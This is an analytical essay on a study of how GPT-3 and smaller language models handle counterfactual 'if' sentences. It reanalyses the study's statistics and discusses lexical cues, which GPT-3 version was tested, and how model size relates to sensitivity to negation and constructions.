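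Even the large drop on the synthetic items does not show that GPT-3 drew the falsity inference. The words "In reality" explicitly return the text to the real world, and the training text contains plenty of information about what real cats eat. A model could reach "fish" by giving little weight to the first sentence once "In reality" appeared, without using "if" or "were" to infer that cats are not vegetarians. The new sentence also replaced "would feed" with "feed", so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the tense from that of the opening phrase.

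### Experiment 3: leaving only the grammar

For the last experiment, Li and colleagues replaced "cats" with "the pets". Cats are known to eat fish, but unspecified pets could be rabbits. They also used "vegetarians" in both contexts. Every synthetic item continued "In fact, people feed the pets with", followed by "fish" or "cabbages":

| Context | First sentence | Ending that fits |
|---|---|---|
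| Counterfactual | If the pets were vegetarians, people would love them. | fish |
| Factual | Because the pets are vegetarians, people love them. | cabbages |
| None | (omitted) | none required; shows the baseline preference |

The contexts differ in three places: "if" or "because", "were" or "are", and "would love" or "love". A model needs to use at least one of these differences to change its preference in the right direction. "In fact" follows both sentences, so it cannot explain a change by itself, although it introduces further detail after "because" and a contrast with the supposition after "if".

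In one passage from the human-study set, Helen's bank balance would be in credit if she had received her first student loan. When she checks the balance, she is either "worried" or "happy". "Worried" fits this version, and "happy" fits the version that uses "because" instead of "if".

Some of these passages require more inference than the pets items do. Ferguson pointed out that the endings depend on different parts of the conditional. Karl feels cold while waiting for a train because he was not wearing a jacket, which is the opposite of the antecedent. But Susan arrives late for work because she did not rush, which is the opposite of the consequent. To predict "late", a reader has to infer that she did not rush from the statement that she would have rushed if it had rained. In the pets items, only the antecedent matters, since whether people love the pets does not affect what the pets eat.

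This time the table gives the percentage of items on which the model preferred the ending that fits the counterfactual context, such as "fish" or "worried". The figure should be high after "if" and low after "because".

| Model | Synthetic: if | Synthetic: because | Synthetic: none | Human-study: if | Human-study: because | Human-study: none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 47.6 | 32.2 | 73.8 | 62.5 | 33.3 | 50.0 |
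| MPNet | 41.4 | 32.3 | 68.5 | 37.5 | 33.3 | 62.5 |
| RoBERTa | 35.7 | 31.3 | 72.5 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| GPT-2 | 35.8 | 32.2 | 72.6 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 33.3 |
| BERT | 53.0 | 53.0 | 71.5 | 45.8 | 33.3 | 50.0 |

On the human-study set, GPT-3 preferred endings like "worried" on 15 of the 24 passages after "if" and on 8 after "because", a difference of 29.2 percentage points and the largest of any model. The total changed by three passages for BERT, by one for MPNet, and not at all for GPT-2 and RoBERTa. GPT-2 had the highest score after "if", 66.7%, but this is not evidence of sensitivity to the grammar, since it preferred the same kind of ending just as often after "because", where that ending was wrong.

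GPT-3 also had the largest difference on the synthetic set, but it was only 15.4 points. MPNet's was 9.1, RoBERTa's 4.4, GPT-2's 3.6 and BERT's zero. Li and colleagues' claim that only GPT-3 was sensitive to the grammar therefore depends on how large a difference must be to count. If sensitivity is defined more loosely, as any change in output caused by the grammar, MPNet may also qualify.

The baselines show how strongly "vegetarians" affected GPT-3. With no first sentence, it preferred fish on 73.8% of the synthetic items. With the counterfactual sentence, the figure fell to 47.6%, so GPT-3 chose cabbages slightly more often than fish. That sentence suggests that the pets are not vegetarians, so it should have left the preference for fish unchanged or strengthened it. After "because", where cabbages was the fitting answer, the preference for fish fell to 32.2%. The "because" sentence lowered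 it by 41.6 points and the "if" sentence by 26.2, so the counterfactual grammar reduced the shift towards cabbages by a little over a third.

The baselines also show that "the pets" was less neutral than Li and colleagues intended. All five models preferred fish on about seven items in ten, perhaps because people write more about feeding pets fish than about feeding them cabbages. This preference does not explain the difference between "if" and "because", since the same pair of foods follows both, but the experiment did not completely remove the influence of world knowledge.

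Li and colleagues attribute GPT-3's better performance on the human-study passages to lexical cues that cancel out. "Student loan", "bank balance" and "in credit" could each go with either worry or happiness, which leaves more room for the grammar to affect the prediction. In the synthetic items, "vegetarians" always favours cabbages, so the grammar has to outweigh a strong cue. Ferguson's materials also contain a passage in which the cue helps. After a sentence about what would happen if Martin were allergic to shellfish, he chooses "prawns" or "chicken" in a restaurant. The fitting ending after "if" is "prawns", which "shellfish" also makes more likely.

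This explanation fits the results, but the two sets differ in many other ways, including subject matter, sentence length and naturalness. Li and colleagues therefore ran further tests on GPT-3 with reworded synthetic items.

### Li, Yu and Ettinger's interpretation

Li and colleagues concluded from the third experiment that GPT-3 shows "real sensitivity to linguistic indicators of counterfactuals", but that "the effect of superficial lexical cues remains strong". They judged that the other four models relied largely on those cues.

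Li and colleagues treat failure and success differently when they discuss understanding. They say in the introduction that most of the models "fail to understand real-world implications of counterfactuals", but in the conclusion they leave open whether GPT-3 understands them. There is some reason for this difference, because sensitivity is compatible with several mechanisms. But the failures also have more than one explanation. A strong lexical cue can hide a weaker response to grammar, which is how Li and colleagues explain GPT-3's lower performance on the synthetic items.

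They suggest that the amount of training text could account for both of their main findings. If a model's training text often mentions that cats eat fish, it may also contain more counterfactual sentences about cats eating something else. The model could then complete a counterfactual about cats by drawing on remembered text, with little reasoning about what would follow from the supposition. This would explain why strong world knowledge might go together with success in Experiment 1.

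Their second suggestion is that GPT-3 might have learned how "If/had" and "Because" change the association between nearby cue words and later words. For example, training text might often mention tofu after "Because she is a vegetarian", and less often after "If she were a vegetarian" followed by "In fact". From enough such examples, a model could learn to raise the probability of related foods more when "vegetarian" follows "because" than when it follows "if". Applied to the pets, this rule would make cabbages less likely after "if" than after "because", as in Experiment 3. The model would not need to represent whether the pets are vegetarians.

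Such a rule would also explain why GPT-3 still favoured cabbages after an "if" sentence containing "vegetarians", since the rule weakens the association without reversing it. But a model that drew the falsity inference on some items and followed the lexical cue on others could produce the same percentages. The three experiments do not distinguish between these possibilities, and Li and colleagues left the question to future work.

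## What the GPT-3 numbers support on closer inspection

Li and colleagues published the percentage of items on which each model preferred an ending, but not the uncertainty in those percentages. A checklist attached to the workshop version marks error bars as not applicable. Rerunning the same sentences through the same model would give much the same result, but a different selection of sentences might not. The counts, intervals and significance tests below for the three experiments are new calculations from the published percentages.

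### Seven passages out of twenty-four

The clearest evidence that GPT-3 responds to counterfactual marking comes from the 24 human-study passages in Experiment 3. GPT-3 preferred the fitting ending on 15 passages after "if" and 16 after "because". According to an appendix, it did so in both versions of 7 passages (29.2%).

GPT-3 was right after "if" but wrong after "because" on 15 − 7 = 8 passages, and the reverse was true on 16 − 7 = 9. Together with the 7 passages it got right both times, these account for all 24, so it was never wrong both times on the same passage.

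A model that is right in both versions has switched endings in the correct direction, and one that is wrong in both has switched in the wrong direction. A model that is right in only one version chose the same ending twice. The same arithmetic works for all five models:

| Model | Switched correctly | Switched wrongly | Same ending both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 7 | 0 | 17 |
| BERT | 3 | 0 | 21 |
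| MPNet | 1 | 0 | 23 |
| RoBERTa | 1 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-2 | 0 | 0 | 24 |

Li and colleagues compare the share of passages that a model got right in both versions with 25%, the result expected from tossing a coin for each version. GPT-3's 29.2% is close to that, but a guesser would switch wrongly as often as correctly, about six times each, and would have only about one chance in a thousand (0.75²⁴) of never switching wrongly. A model that ignores the grammar would choose the same ending for both versions and score zero, as GPT-2 did, so 25% is the wrong comparison for such a model.

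A sign test gives the probability of a result at least this lopsided if switches were equally likely to go either way. For seven correct switches out of seven, it is 2 × (1/2)⁷, or about 0.016, where the factor of 2 accounts for the equally lopsided result of seven wrong switches. This is below the conventional threshold of 0.05, but Li and colleagues tested five models, and the most striking of five results is more likely to be a fluke than a single result would be. The software library *evalci* (2026) corrects for this across every comparison between models. One method it offers, Holm's correction, multiplies the smallest of five p-values by five, which gives 0.078 here. The correction would be unnecessary if Li and colleagues had predicted that GPT-3 would be the exception, but they report no such prediction.

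The claim that only GPT-3 is sensitive also requires comparing it with the other models. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing two models question by question, because models tend to do badly on the same questions. Even in the case most favourable to GPT-3, where it switched correctly on all three passages that BERT did, GPT-3 would be ahead on four passages and BERT on none, which gives a p-value of 0.125. The passages therefore don't establish that GPT-3 is more sensitive than BERT.

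They are also too few to show that the other models are insensitive. A two-sided sign test can't reach 0.05 with fewer than six switches, even if all of them are correct. On the synthetic set, GPT-3's difference between "if" and "because" was 15.4 points. Detecting a difference of that size four times out of five would take about 155 items in each context, according to the planning formula in *evalci*, although a paired comparison could need fewer.

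The usual error bars are also less reliable for small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with known true scores. With 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true score 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it less often. When a model gets every question wrong, the usual formula gives a margin of error of zero. For GPT-2's 0 out of 24, this would imply certainty that it never switches correctly. Bowyer and colleagues recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval. By that method, the true rate of correct switching on passages like these could be anywhere from 0% to 14% for GPT-2, 4% to 31% for BERT and 15% to 49% for GPT-3.

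### How a sensitive model can still be wrong

GPT-3's seven correct switches are compatible with poor comprehension. It chose the same ending in both versions of the other 17 passages, so eight of its 15 correct answers after "if" were endings it also chose after "because". If a person thought that most of these stories ended the same way whether or not the first event had happened, they would not be following the stories well.

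A weak response to grammar produces this pattern when a model already has strong preferences. Suppose each passage has two possible endings, such as "worried", which fits "if", and "happy", which fits "because". Suppose also that replacing "because" with "if" always raises the log-probability of "worried" minus that of "happy" by 1. If the difference is −0.5 after "because", it becomes +0.5 after "if", and the model switches from "happy" to "worried". If it starts at −3, it becomes −2, and the model still prefers "happy". If it starts at +2, the model prefers "worried" both times. Every switch is in the correct direction, but the model switches only on passages where the two endings were already close in probability.

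The published counts therefore can't show whether GPT-3 responded to the grammar on seven passages or on all 24. The log-probabilities could, because they would include changes too small to reverse a preference. Li and colleagues had the log-probabilities but scored each comparison only as a win or a loss. Miller advises researchers to analyse probabilities directly where they can. In one of his examples, replacing each probability with the model's preferred answer triples the variance of the scores. The average change in log-probability would measure sensitivity better and might also reveal small responses in the other models.

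Ferguson's passages have some flaws as a test for models. The two groups of endings are matched for length and frequency only on average, so individual pairs can differ. In one passage about a skier, the endings are "no problems" and "crutches", and the two-word ending is at a disadvantage because the log-probabilities of its words are added. Ferguson also recognised that endings matched for length and frequency are not necessarily equally predictable. These differences can't by themselves make a model's preferred ending switch between "if" and "because", since the same two endings follow both, but they can prevent a switch.

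A misprint could explain one of GPT-3's switches. In Ferguson's published list, the unfitting ending of the passage about Helen's garden is spelled "disppointed" in the "because" version and "disappointed" in the "if" version. If Li and colleagues copied the misspelling, it could have made GPT-3 less likely to produce that ending after "because", regardless of grammar. Removing one correct switch would raise the p-value from 0.016 to 0.031, before any correction for the number of models.

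### How much the grammar contributed on the synthetic items

On the synthetic items about pets, the "if" sentence lowered GPT-3's preference for fish from 73.8% to 47.6%, and the "because" sentence lowered it to 32.2%. It is tempting to treat the 26.2-point drop after "if" as the size of the lexical cue and the 15.4-point gap between "if" and "because" as the size of the grammatical effect. But the percentage after "if" already reflects both influences. If their effects simply add up, then:

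47.6 = 73.8 − L + G₁

32.2 = 73.8 − L − G₂

Here L is the pull of "vegetarians" towards cabbages, G₁ is the push towards fish from the "if" grammar, and G₂ is the push towards cabbages from the "because" grammar. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives G₁ + G₂ = 15.4, and rearranging the first gives L = 26.2 + G₁. If neither G₁ nor G₂ is negative, L lies between 26.2 and 41.6 points. In that case, the lexical cue (L) was between 1.7 and 2.7 times as strong as the whole grammatical contrast (G₁ + G₂).

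A more precise estimate would need a context that mentions vegetarians without saying what the pets eat, such as "The neighbours are vegetarians, and people love them". This would also separate the effect of the word "vegetarians" from the effect of having a first sentence at all.

Averaged over the two contexts, GPT-3 was right on 57.7% of the synthetic items. A model that always chose the same ending in both contexts would score 50%, since it would be right once and wrong once on every pair. On the human-study passages, GPT-3 was right in 31 of 48 cases, or 64.6%.

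The size of the synthetic set makes these results look more certain than they are. The workshop version gives 6,480 sentences for each of the two contexts. If the sentences were independent, the standard error of GPT-3's 15.4-point difference would be about 0.85 points, and chance could not plausibly explain it. But the smaller differences for MPNet (9.1), RoBERTa (4.4) and GPT-2 (3.6) would also be statistically significant, which would contradict the claim that only GPT-3 is sensitive.

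The sentences are not independent, because many come from the same template. A model that associates vegetarians with cabbages will probably make the same choice whether the text mentions families or breeders. Researchers can allow for this with clustered standard errors, which account for similar scores within a group of questions. When Miller applied them to a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error was 3.05 times as large as under the usual formula. If the standard errors here increased by the same factor, the differences for GPT-3 and MPNet would still be significant, but those for RoBERTa and GPT-2 would not.

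The correction for the pets items could be larger, since one template can produce hundreds of sentences. In the extreme case, all the sentences from a template give the same result, and each template counts as a single observation. GPT-3's difference would then need about 76 templates to be significant, or fewer with a paired comparison. Li and colleagues do not report how many templates they used. If they used only a few, clustered standard errors may not be enough, because Bowyer and colleagues found that these errors also produce unreliable intervals with little data. The 15.4-point difference therefore precisely measures how GPT-3 handled these templates, but it may not predict how GPT-3 would handle others.

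### What happened when the wording changed

To test their idea that opposing lexical cues cancel out in the human-study passages, Li and colleagues selected synthetic items on which GPT-3 had no strong preference without context. GPT-3 chose fish on 42.5% of them. One version of their example begins "If the pet had loved vegetables, it would be very surprising", and the other begins "Because the pet loved vegetables, it was very surprising". Both continue "In fact, people feed the pet with".

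They then added the word "meat" as a cue for fish, in two different positions. The fitting endings stayed the same, since the pet in the "because" version still loves vegetables. The first two columns of figures show how often GPT-3 preferred fish:

| Wording | After "if" (%) | After "because" (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "vegetables" | 34.8 | 27.3 | +7.5 |
| "vegetables rather than meat" | 48.5 | 47.0 | +1.5 |
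| "instead of meat", placed before "vegetables" | 28.5 | 33.8 | −5.3 |

Adding "rather than meat" raised the preference for fish after "because" by 19.7 points, although the sentence now explicitly described a pet that loved vegetables and not meat. Li and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence of a strong lexical effect. The same test also counts against their explanation of the human-study results. With "vegetables" and "meat" both present, GPT-3 was almost evenly divided between fish and cabbages, so the two cues roughly cancelled out. On their explanation, the grammar should then have had more influence, but its effect fell from 7.5 points to 1.5. However, the added phrase made the sentences more complicated, which could have hidden some of the effect.

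With "instead of meat", the difference was in the wrong direction. Li and colleagues attribute the lower preference for fish to distance, because "meat" was further from the missing word. That fits the "because" sentences, where the preference for fish was stronger than with no "meat" but weaker than with "meat" close by. It does not fully explain the "if" sentences. A cue weakened by distance should still have favoured fish a little, but the percentage was 6.3 points lower than with no mention of meat. The awkward word order, "If instead of meat, the pet had loved vegetables", may have contributed.

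Another test gave much stronger evidence of sensitivity to grammar. Li and colleagues changed "people feed the pet with" to "people would feed the pet with" and kept the "if" sentence before it. With "would", the second sentence describes what would happen if the pet had loved vegetables, so "cabbages" is the fitting ending. GPT-3's preference for "fish" fell from 34.8% to 14.0%, a 20.8-point shift in the right direction. Both versions used the same food words, so a simple association between "vegetables" and "cabbages" cannot explain the change.

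However, this was an easier test than the one in Experiment 3 because the lexical cue also favoured cabbages, and the grammar only had to strengthen that cue, not overcome it. The test also lacked controls with "would feed" after the "because" sentence or without a first sentence. "Would" may have made cabbages more likely regardless of the supposition, and these controls would show how much of the change came from combining the two sentences.

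Deleting "In fact" had almost no effect. Li and colleagues expected the deletion to make fish less likely, since the phrase helps return the text to the real world, but the preference for fish rose slightly, to 35.5%. Replacing the full stop before "in fact" with a comma lowered the preference for fish to 28.7%. They count this drop as sensitivity because they judged that the comma made cabbages the more logical ending. That judgement is doubtful, because "people feed the pet" still describes what people actually do.

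The two versions of the paper also give different sizes for these tests. The conference version reports 10,000 items in total, or 1,000 for each of the ten conditions if they were equal in size. The workshop version reports 100 sentences per condition, with the same percentages. The larger number is more plausible, because 100 sentences can't yield a figure such as 34.8%. The 7.5-point difference between "if" and "because" is about 3.6 standard errors with 1,000 independent sentences per condition, but only about 1.2 with 100. The effect of "would feed" is clear with either number, assuming the sentences are independent.

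### Returning to cats in the real world

In Experiment 2, GPT-3 could have reached the right ending from the words "In reality" and what it had learned about cats, but the supposition still made errors more common. It preferred the wrong ending, such as "cabbages", on 28.0% of the synthetic items, about twice as often as when there was no first sentence (14.7%).

The interference was greater on the 32 human-study passages. The supposition raised GPT-3's total of imagined-world endings from 6 to 22, and "In reality" lowered it only to 18. Most of the supposition's effect therefore remained even when the text was explicitly about the real world.

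Neither this drop of four passages nor RoBERTa's drop of five is statistically significant. Even if no passage moved in the opposite direction, the sign test gives p-values of 0.125 for GPT-3 and 0.0625 for RoBERTa.

The rewording tests may help explain the much larger fall on the synthetic set, where "In reality" appeared together with a change from "would feed" to "feed". In the tests with pets, the verb form had a large effect and "In fact" had very little. If "In reality" behaves like "In fact", much of GPT-3's success in Experiment 2 came from the verb form, which would be better evidence of grammatical sensitivity than a response to an explicit phrase. But "In reality" is a stronger signal than "In fact", and Li and colleagues did not test it separately.

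### Does knowing the facts make them easier to set aside?

The conclusion that world knowledge helps models override that same knowledge has much weaker support. If Li and colleagues subtracted in the order they describe, the correlations behind this conclusion show only that a model's baseline preferences persist after a supposition.

BERT's results suggest that this is what happened. It had the highest correlation of any model on the human-study passages, 0.91, but it barely responded to the context. It preferred the imagined-world ending on 15 of the 32 passages after the counterfactual sentence and on 14 after the factual one. According to the appendix, BERT was right in both versions of 9.4% of the passages, or three. It therefore switched correctly on those three, switched wrongly on two and chose the same ending on the other 27.

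Persistence explains the correlation more simply than the idea that BERT overrode its knowledge most strongly where that knowledge was strongest. BERT usually chose the same ending after the factual and counterfactual sentences, so under that idea both sentences must have had nearly the same effect. This makes little sense, because the factual sentence supports the real-world ending. A model unaffected by the first sentence would have the same preferences with and without it, so the correlation would be 1. GPT-3 responded most to the context and had the lowest correlation on these passages, 0.70, which also fits persistence. The synthetic set does not show such a clear pattern.

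The workshop version instead correlated the model's no-context preference with whether it chose the correct ending after the counterfactual sentence, and reported coefficients from 0.47 to 0.75. But it describes the subtraction in the same order, so a positive coefficient would again mean that models did better where their preference for the real-world ending was weaker.

The conference paper shows signs of incomplete revision from the earlier version. It says that every coefficient is at least 0.69, but its table gives 0.61 for MPNet on the synthetic set. For GPT-3 on the human-study set, the coefficient rose from 0.49 to 0.70 between versions while the p-value stayed at 0.004. With 32 passages, a coefficient of 0.49 does give a p-value of about 0.004, but 0.70 would give one far below 0.001. These slips don't show which way Li and colleagues subtracted, though their released code could.

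A more direct test would group the items by how strongly a model prefers the real-world ending when given no context, then count how often the supposition reverses that preference in each group. If knowledge helps, reversals should be more common where the original preference is stronger.

Comparing whole models doesn't support the claim either, because models that start with a low percentage of imagined-world endings have more room to rise. According to the workshop version, GPT-3, RoBERTa and MPNet had the strongest real-world preferences on the human-study passages and also the largest increases in imagined-world endings. But RoBERTa rose from 21.9% and GPT-2 from 40.6%, and both reached 53.1%.

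### The missing human comparison

It isn't entirely clear which sentences produced the synthetic results. The conference paper illustrates Experiment 1 with "If cats were vegetarians" and a choice between fish and cabbages, while the workshop version has "If cats had liked vegetables" and a choice between fish and carrots. In the rewording tests, the sentence about feeding "the pet" was originally about feeding "Mary". Yet the percentages are the same in both versions. The examples may all come from one varied dataset, or Li and colleagues may have changed the examples without repeating the experiments.

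The workshop version makes the same substitution in a sensible sentence, "If cats had loved greens". The strangest example, "If cats were greens", may have appeared when the authors replaced "loved vegetables" with "were vegetarians" in their illustration. If so, GPT-3 may never have received it. The wording also matters for the falsity inference, because "had loved" suggests more strongly than "were" that the condition is false. Results from a dataset that mixes the two forms would average over stronger and weaker counterfactual marking.

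Nobody has reported how people choose between the two endings on the synthetic items. For the passages in the small set, Ferguson measured reading times, not choices. Her readers answered at least 90% of the comprehension questions correctly, but those questions followed only half of the passages and didn't ask readers to pick an ending. Many of Thompson and Byrne's participants did not choose the opposite facts when asked directly. People might therefore choose fish well below 100% of the time after "If the pets were vegetarians", particularly if they suspect that the word "vegetarians" is there for a reason.

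Without human results on the synthetic set, we cannot tell whether GPT-3's 47.6% after "if" is far below human performance or fairly close to it. Asking people to choose between fish and cabbages in both the "if" and "because" contexts would provide that comparison. GPT-3's failure to distinguish "if" from "because" on most of the human-study passages is harder to excuse, since people in Ferguson and Cane's study completed passages of this kind correctly when they had time.

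## Whether model size explains the result

GPT-3 was by far the largest of the five models, but Li and colleagues don't conclude that only a very large model could produce the result. When they speculate about the cause, they mention how much text GPT-3 had seen. Their comparison can't separate the effect of model size from that of the amount of training text, because GPT-3 differed from the other models in nearly everything that a developer can vary.

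### More than one difference between the models

Li and colleagues used the smallest versions of GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and MPNet, which have roughly 110 to 125 million parameters each. The original GPT-3 has at least 1,400 times as many. No two models in the study differ only in size. Larger versions of the other models were freely available, including a BERT with 340 million parameters and a GPT-2 with 1.5 billion, and OpenAI sold access to three smaller versions of GPT-3, called ada, babbage and curie. Testing either group would have shown whether the response to "if" grows with size within one family.

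The last column below gives the difference between "if" and "because" on the synthetic items of Experiment 3:

| Model | Parameters | Training text | Training objective | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 110 million | 16 GB | fill gaps | 0 |
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 40 GB | next word | 3.6 |
| RoBERTa | 125 million | 160 GB | fill gaps | 4.4 |
| MPNet | 110 million | 160 GB | fill gaps, shuffled order | 9.1 |
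| GPT-3 (original) | 175 billion | over 1,000 GB | next word | 15.4 |

The four small models are almost the same size, yet their differences range from 0 to 9.1 points. Size can't explain that range, which is wider than the 6.3-point gap between MPNet and GPT-3. Some of the variation may be noise, since many synthetic sentences share a template, but MPNet's lead over BERT is large enough that training probably contributed to it.

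The differences also rise with the amount of training text, which fits Li and colleagues' suggestion about exposure. But with only five models, other properties fit the result just as well. For example, the scores rise with release date, from BERT in October 2018 to GPT-3 in May 2020. Later models also tended to have more training text, better training procedures and more computing power.

The training objective is another possible explanation. *CxMP* compared models of similar size on sentences whose grammar conveys part of their meaning. RoBERTa's small version scored 57.3%, ahead of two next-word models, GPT-2 with 345 million parameters (53.7%) and Pythia with 410 million (54.4%). Pythia had more parameters than the small RoBERTa and about five times as much training text. The larger RoBERTa, with 355 million parameters, scored 67.4%. Learning to fill gaps using the words on both sides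 seems to have helped on this test, so GPT-3 may have outscored the gap-filling models despite its training objective. This is only a guess, because the two kinds of model also need different scoring methods.

### Which GPT-3?

In a footnote to the conference paper, Li and colleagues report that they used text-davinci-003 and ran their experiments from April to August 2022. These statements can't both be true, because OpenAI released text-davinci-003 on 28 November 2022. A post from that day by the OpenAI researcher Jan Leike, included in The Decoder's *GPT-3.5*, confirms the date.

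The December 2022 workshop version by Li and colleagues contains the same scores but doesn't name a version of GPT-3. If they had used text-davinci-003, they would have had only days to run their experiments before the workshop. They more likely used an earlier model and gave the wrong name when they revised the paper. The obvious candidate is text-davinci-002, OpenAI's most advanced general text model at the time, but the original GPT-3 was also available.

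The version matters because these models had different training. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models*, pieced together their history from OpenAI's documentation:

| Model | Starting point | Training that OpenAI described |
|---|---|---|
| davinci | none | text prediction (the original GPT-3) |
| text-davinci-001 | davinci | imitation of good answers |
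| code-davinci-002 | a descendant of GPT-3 | text and billions of lines of computer code |
| text-davinci-002 | code-davinci-002 | imitation of good answers |
| text-davinci-003 | text-davinci-002 | reinforcement learning from human comparisons |

The "good answers" were examples people had written, along with model outputs that raters had scored 7 out of 7. For text-davinci-003, OpenAI used a scoring model built from people's comparisons, as it had for InstructGPT. Ye and colleagues class text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 as GPT-3.5, a name OpenAI made public only later. In 2022 most users called them GPT-3. OpenAI has not explained exactly how the initial training of the GPT-3.5 models differed from that of the original GPT-3.

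If Li and colleagues used the original davinci, their result came from text prediction alone. With either of the later models, the computer code, the human-written examples or the ratings may also have contributed. Code contains many "if" statements, but nobody has shown that learning them helps a model with English counterfactuals.

Some evidence suggests that the final tuning mattered little. Leike said that text-davinci-003 scored higher on human preference ratings "without being fundamentally more capable" than its base model, and that the tuning needed very little computing power or data compared with the initial training. Ye and colleagues found that text-davinci-003 did about as well as text-davinci-002 on most of their language tasks and worse on two. Text-davinci-002 was better than code-davinci-002 at matching sentences by meaning and at working out what pronouns refer to, but similar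 or worse on the other tasks. These comparisons are rough, because Ye and colleagues tested code-davinci-002 on only 100 examples per dataset and text-davinci-003 on thousands.

However, tuning can change a model's answers without giving it any new fundamental ability. Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* tested text-davinci-002 and its successor, text-davinci-003, on labelling 250 Yelp reviews of restaurants and shops as positive, negative or neutral. With four worked examples in the request, text-davinci-002 was right 91.6% of the time and text-davinci-003 87.2%. Without examples, text-davinci-003 scored more than 30% higher than text-davinci-002. Scale AI supplied the human feedback for the newer model, so it had an interest in a good result, but it also reported the test on which that model did worse. Tuning that can change scores this much could also have raised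 or lowered a 15.4-point difference between "if" and "because".

OpenAI shut down text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 in January 2024, so nobody outside the company can rerun the sentences to find out which model produced the published percentages. Li and colleagues' records might still show which one it was.

### Negation and quantifiers

Researchers have varied size more carefully with other grammatical contrasts. The results for negation show why "larger models do better" is an unsafe assumption.

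Ettinger tested two versions of BERT, with 110 and 340 million parameters. Both failed every simple negated sentence, but the larger one did better with exchanged roles. On sentences like the one about the waitress and the customer, the smaller BERT favoured the sensible order in 75.0% of pairs and the larger in 86.4%. That is a difference of five pairs out of 44, so it is suggestive at best. The smaller model also predicted "killed" and "bitten" whether the attacker was the bear or the girl, while the larger one predicted them only for the bear.

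Kassner and Schütze (2019) ran a much larger test of the same two models in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*. They took statements of fact with a missing word, such as "Birds can ___", and negated them ("Birds cannot ___"), producing 42,867 negated sentences. They then compared each model's ranking of possible answers before and after the negation. In all eight groups of facts, the rankings were less similar for the larger BERT, which means it responded more to the negation. In six of the groups, though, its similarity score was only about one to three points lower, on a scale where 100 means identical rankings.

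The larger BERT was a little more sensitive to negation but still badly wrong. Its top answer was often the same in both versions. For example, it completed "Birds cannot" with "fly", and gave that word a slightly higher probability than it did after "Birds can".

Kassner and Schütze also changed the training while keeping the size fixed. They trained a small BERT from scratch on invented facts, with equal numbers of positive and negative sentences. It reproduced about 90% of the facts it had seen but only 20% of new ones. After further training on sentences labelled true or false, it classified new sentences perfectly. Judging a sentence is a different task from filling a gap, so the two results aren't directly comparable. But the experiment shows that a model with 110 million parameters can learn to use "not" when the training requires it, so BERT's failure on negation was not simply due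 to its size.

*Language models are not naysayers* (2023) extended the tests to GPT-3, InstructGPT and the open GPT-Neo family. Truong and colleagues found that these models were often insensitive to negation and reasoned poorly with it. Instruction tuning gave promising results, and they concluded that better training methods were needed, not just larger models. Since instruction tuning may make a difference, this is another reason it matters which version of GPT-3 Li and colleagues tested.

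Larger models sometimes do worse than smaller ones, a pattern known as inverse scaling. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest launched in 2022, collected tasks that show this pattern. One winning task added negation to multiple-choice questions, so that the answer to the original question became the wrong one. When there are two options, a model that guesses will be right about half the time, but a model that knows the original answer and overlooks "not" will do worse. Extra knowledge therefore lowers a model's score on this task until the model can also handle the negation.

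The trend can reverse at larger sizes. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran the contest's eleven winning tasks on models with up to 540 billion parameters, nearly twice the previous maximum. On six of the tasks, performance fell and then recovered as the models grew. Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Positive Scaling*, found that performance on negated questions fell, rose, or fell and then rose with size, depending on the models and prompts. They suggested that knowledge of the answers improves steadily with size, while the ability to handle negation stays poor for a while and then improves quickly.

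A small example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose that association pulls a model towards "bird" after "A robin is", while the word "not" pushes it towards "tree". Both effects are differences in log-probability, and the model is right if the push is stronger:

| Model | Pull towards "bird" | Push from "not" | Ending preferred after "not" | Right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.5 | 1 | tree | yes |
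| Medium | 4 | 2 | bird | no |
| Large | 5 | 7 | tree | yes |

The model's sensitivity to "not" increases at every step, from 1 to 2 to 7, but its accuracy falls before it recovers. A falling score on negated sentences therefore doesn't show that larger models are less sensitive to grammar. The same applies to Li and colleagues' sentences about pets. A larger model might respond more strongly to "if" and still choose cabbages more often, because it has also learned a stronger link between vegetarians and cabbages.

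Research on quantifiers led to a dispute over this point. The familiar word "crops" is a much better ending for "Most farmers grow" than for "Few farmers grow". Michaelov and Bergen (2022), in *"Rarely" a problem?*, gave 22 next-word models 960 such sentences from two studies of human brain responses. All the models did poorly after words like "few", and the larger ones generally did worse. Gupta (2023), in *Probing Quantifier Comprehension in Large Language Models*, attributed this result to the method. When he measured how well models distinguished "few" from "most", they improved with size but still weren't very good at it. Both findings can be true if, as models get larger, the effect of word association grows faster than their sensitivity to the quantifier.

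The error-free results in *Not What You Meant* suggest that current models have largely overcome the early failures on negation. It is harder to say where these models would fall on the older curves, because tests like Michaelov and Bergen's need the probabilities of particular words. *CxMP* had to question GPT-5 in ordinary text because the model's probabilities were not accessible.

### Constructions

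A construction is a pattern with its own meaning, beyond the meanings of its words. "The harder you work, the stronger you become" means that how strong you become depends on how hard you work, although no word in it means "depends". Counterfactual conditionals are similar, since the falsity inference comes from the pattern of "if", past tense and "would".

Weissweiler, Hofmann and colleagues (2022), in *The better your syntax, the better your semantics?*, tested BERT, RoBERTa and the related model DeBERTa on sentences with this "the more, the more" pattern. All three could recognise the pattern but failed to use its meaning. For example, a model that understands the sentence above should infer that if Anna works harder than Maria, Anna becomes stronger.

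*CxMP* includes this pattern among its nine constructions and is one of the cleaner tests of size, because its ten Pythia models range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters but share the same training text. Scores on most constructions rose with size, and on several they stayed near chance until about 1.4 billion parameters. Scores on two of the more unusual patterns, "the more, the more" and "let alone", improved substantially only in larger models. All four of Li and colleagues' small models have fewer than 1.4 billion parameters, so these results give the best support for the idea that those models were too small.

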